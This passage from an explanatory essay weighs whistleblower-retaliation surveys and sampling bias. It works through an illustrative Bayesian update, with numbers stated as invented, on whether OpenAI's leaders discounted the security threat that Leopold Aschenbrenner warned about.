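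Australian public servants reported better treatment. In a 2006 and 2007 survey of 23,000 of them, which drew 7,663 replies, only 22% of the whistleblowers said managers or colleagues had treated them badly, according to the Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), a Queensland agency. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* reports that in a later study of Australia and New Zealand, 42% said they had been treated unfairly and 81.6% reported negative repercussions of some kind. The rate evidently depends heavily on what researchers count as mistreatment.

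The employer matters at least as much. Smith and Brown found that the share of whistleblowers who complained of bad treatment by management ranged from close to zero in some agencies to 46% in others, so an average can't establish what OpenAI was like in 2023.

Still, the surveys make part of Aschenbrenner's account believable. Managers often react badly to an unwelcome report, and ECI says its earlier research found that retaliation starts within three weeks and generally lasts a year or longer. Aschenbrenner says leadership showed its displeasure within days, and OpenAI fired him months later.

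The surveys offer less support for the claim that the memo cost him his job. The bad treatment Smith and Brown describe was mostly behavior such as intimidation, heavy scrutiny of people's work and ostracism. But their survey and ECI's would both tend to miss dismissals because they questioned people who currently had jobs. The surveys are also about misconduct, whereas Aschenbrenner was reporting a security weakness, which managers may find less threatening than an accusation of fraud.

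### Why known cases look worse than they are

Smith and Brown compared two groups of Australian whistleblowers, one from a large survey of public servants and the other made up largely of people who had answered a call for volunteers. The second group generally had worse experiences. The researchers' explanation is that people who had largely put the matter behind them were less likely to volunteer. In the large survey, at least 70% of those who had reported wrongdoing of public interest said that managers and colleagues treated them well or no differently.

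News coverage has the same effect, probably more strongly. Suppose 100 employees take a warning to their boards and their companies fire ten of them. If five of those ten tell their stories in public, and only one of the other 90 does, the public hears of six cases, five of which ended in a firing, so the rate appears to be 83% when it is really 10%.

If OpenAI's leaders had thanked Aschenbrenner and fixed the problems, hardly anyone outside the company would have heard of the memo. So it isn't surprising that the best-known warning about the company's security was followed by a dismissal.

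There is some bias in the other direction. Dyck and colleagues point out that whistleblowers weighed the personal consequences and decided to go ahead, so the consequences may look milder in their cases than they would have been for employees who kept quiet. That bias comes from who chooses to speak up, and among those who do, the public still hears mostly from the ones it went badly for.

### A worked update

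Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true.

The example below compares only two explanations, that leaders discounted the threat and that they accepted it but resented how Aschenbrenner raised it. It starts with even odds, and all the numbers are invented.

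| Evidence | Chance if leaders discounted the threat | Chance if they resented the route | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they discounted the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| HR reprimands him for going to the board | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 45% |
| Leaders refuse to fund basic measures | 80% | 20% | 4 | 77% |

The reprimand is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believed Aschenbrenner's warning. Leaders who resent an employee for going over their heads will often want to punish him, but so may leaders who think the threat is overblown and dislike answering directors' questions about it. On these numbers, the reprimand if anything slightly favours the view that leaders believed him. People who cite the HR warning as proof that OpenAI didn't care about espionage are therefore drawing the opposite conclusion from the one it weakly supports.

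A refusal to pay for basic security measures is much better evidence that leaders don't expect a serious theft than a dismissal is. Leaders who expect a theft have much more reason to buy cheap protection, so a refusal raises the probability that they don't expect one from 45% to 77%.

The firing adds little to this comparison. Both kinds of leaders might fire him for roughly the same reasons they might reprimand him. And if the company fired him partly because it had already reprimanded him, treating the reprimand and the firing as separate evidence would count some of the same evidence twice. The firing is more relevant to whether OpenAI was sincerely enforcing confidentiality.

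### If his account is only partly accurate

The jump to 77% depends on a claim that only Aschenbrenner has made in this form. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his claim accurately reflects what leaders did, and a 50% chance that he would have made it regardless, perhaps because he never saw the security budget. The chance of hearing the claim from him is then 90% if leaders discounted the threat (half of 80% plus half of 100%) and 60% if they accepted it (half of 20% plus half of 100%). The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the probability that leaders discounted the threat from 77% to 56%.

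Doubting the reprimand to the same degree only raises the result from 56% to 58%, because the reprimand was weak evidence to begin with.

He could also be right that leadership refused the measures but wrong to call them basic. A leader who was very worried about China might still have refused to cut researchers' access to the weights as sharply as some of RAND's experts wanted. If leaders who accepted the threat would have refused such restrictive measures 60% of the time instead of 20%, the final probability is 53%, close to where it started.

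The conclusion also depends on what a reader believed beforehand. A reader who saw only a 20% chance that OpenAI's leaders discounted the threat would move to 45% after fully accepting both of Aschenbrenner's claims, but to 24% after giving the funding claim only half credit. OpenAI's 2023 security budget and a list of the requests the company turned down would be far more useful to that reader than Aschenbrenner's personnel file.
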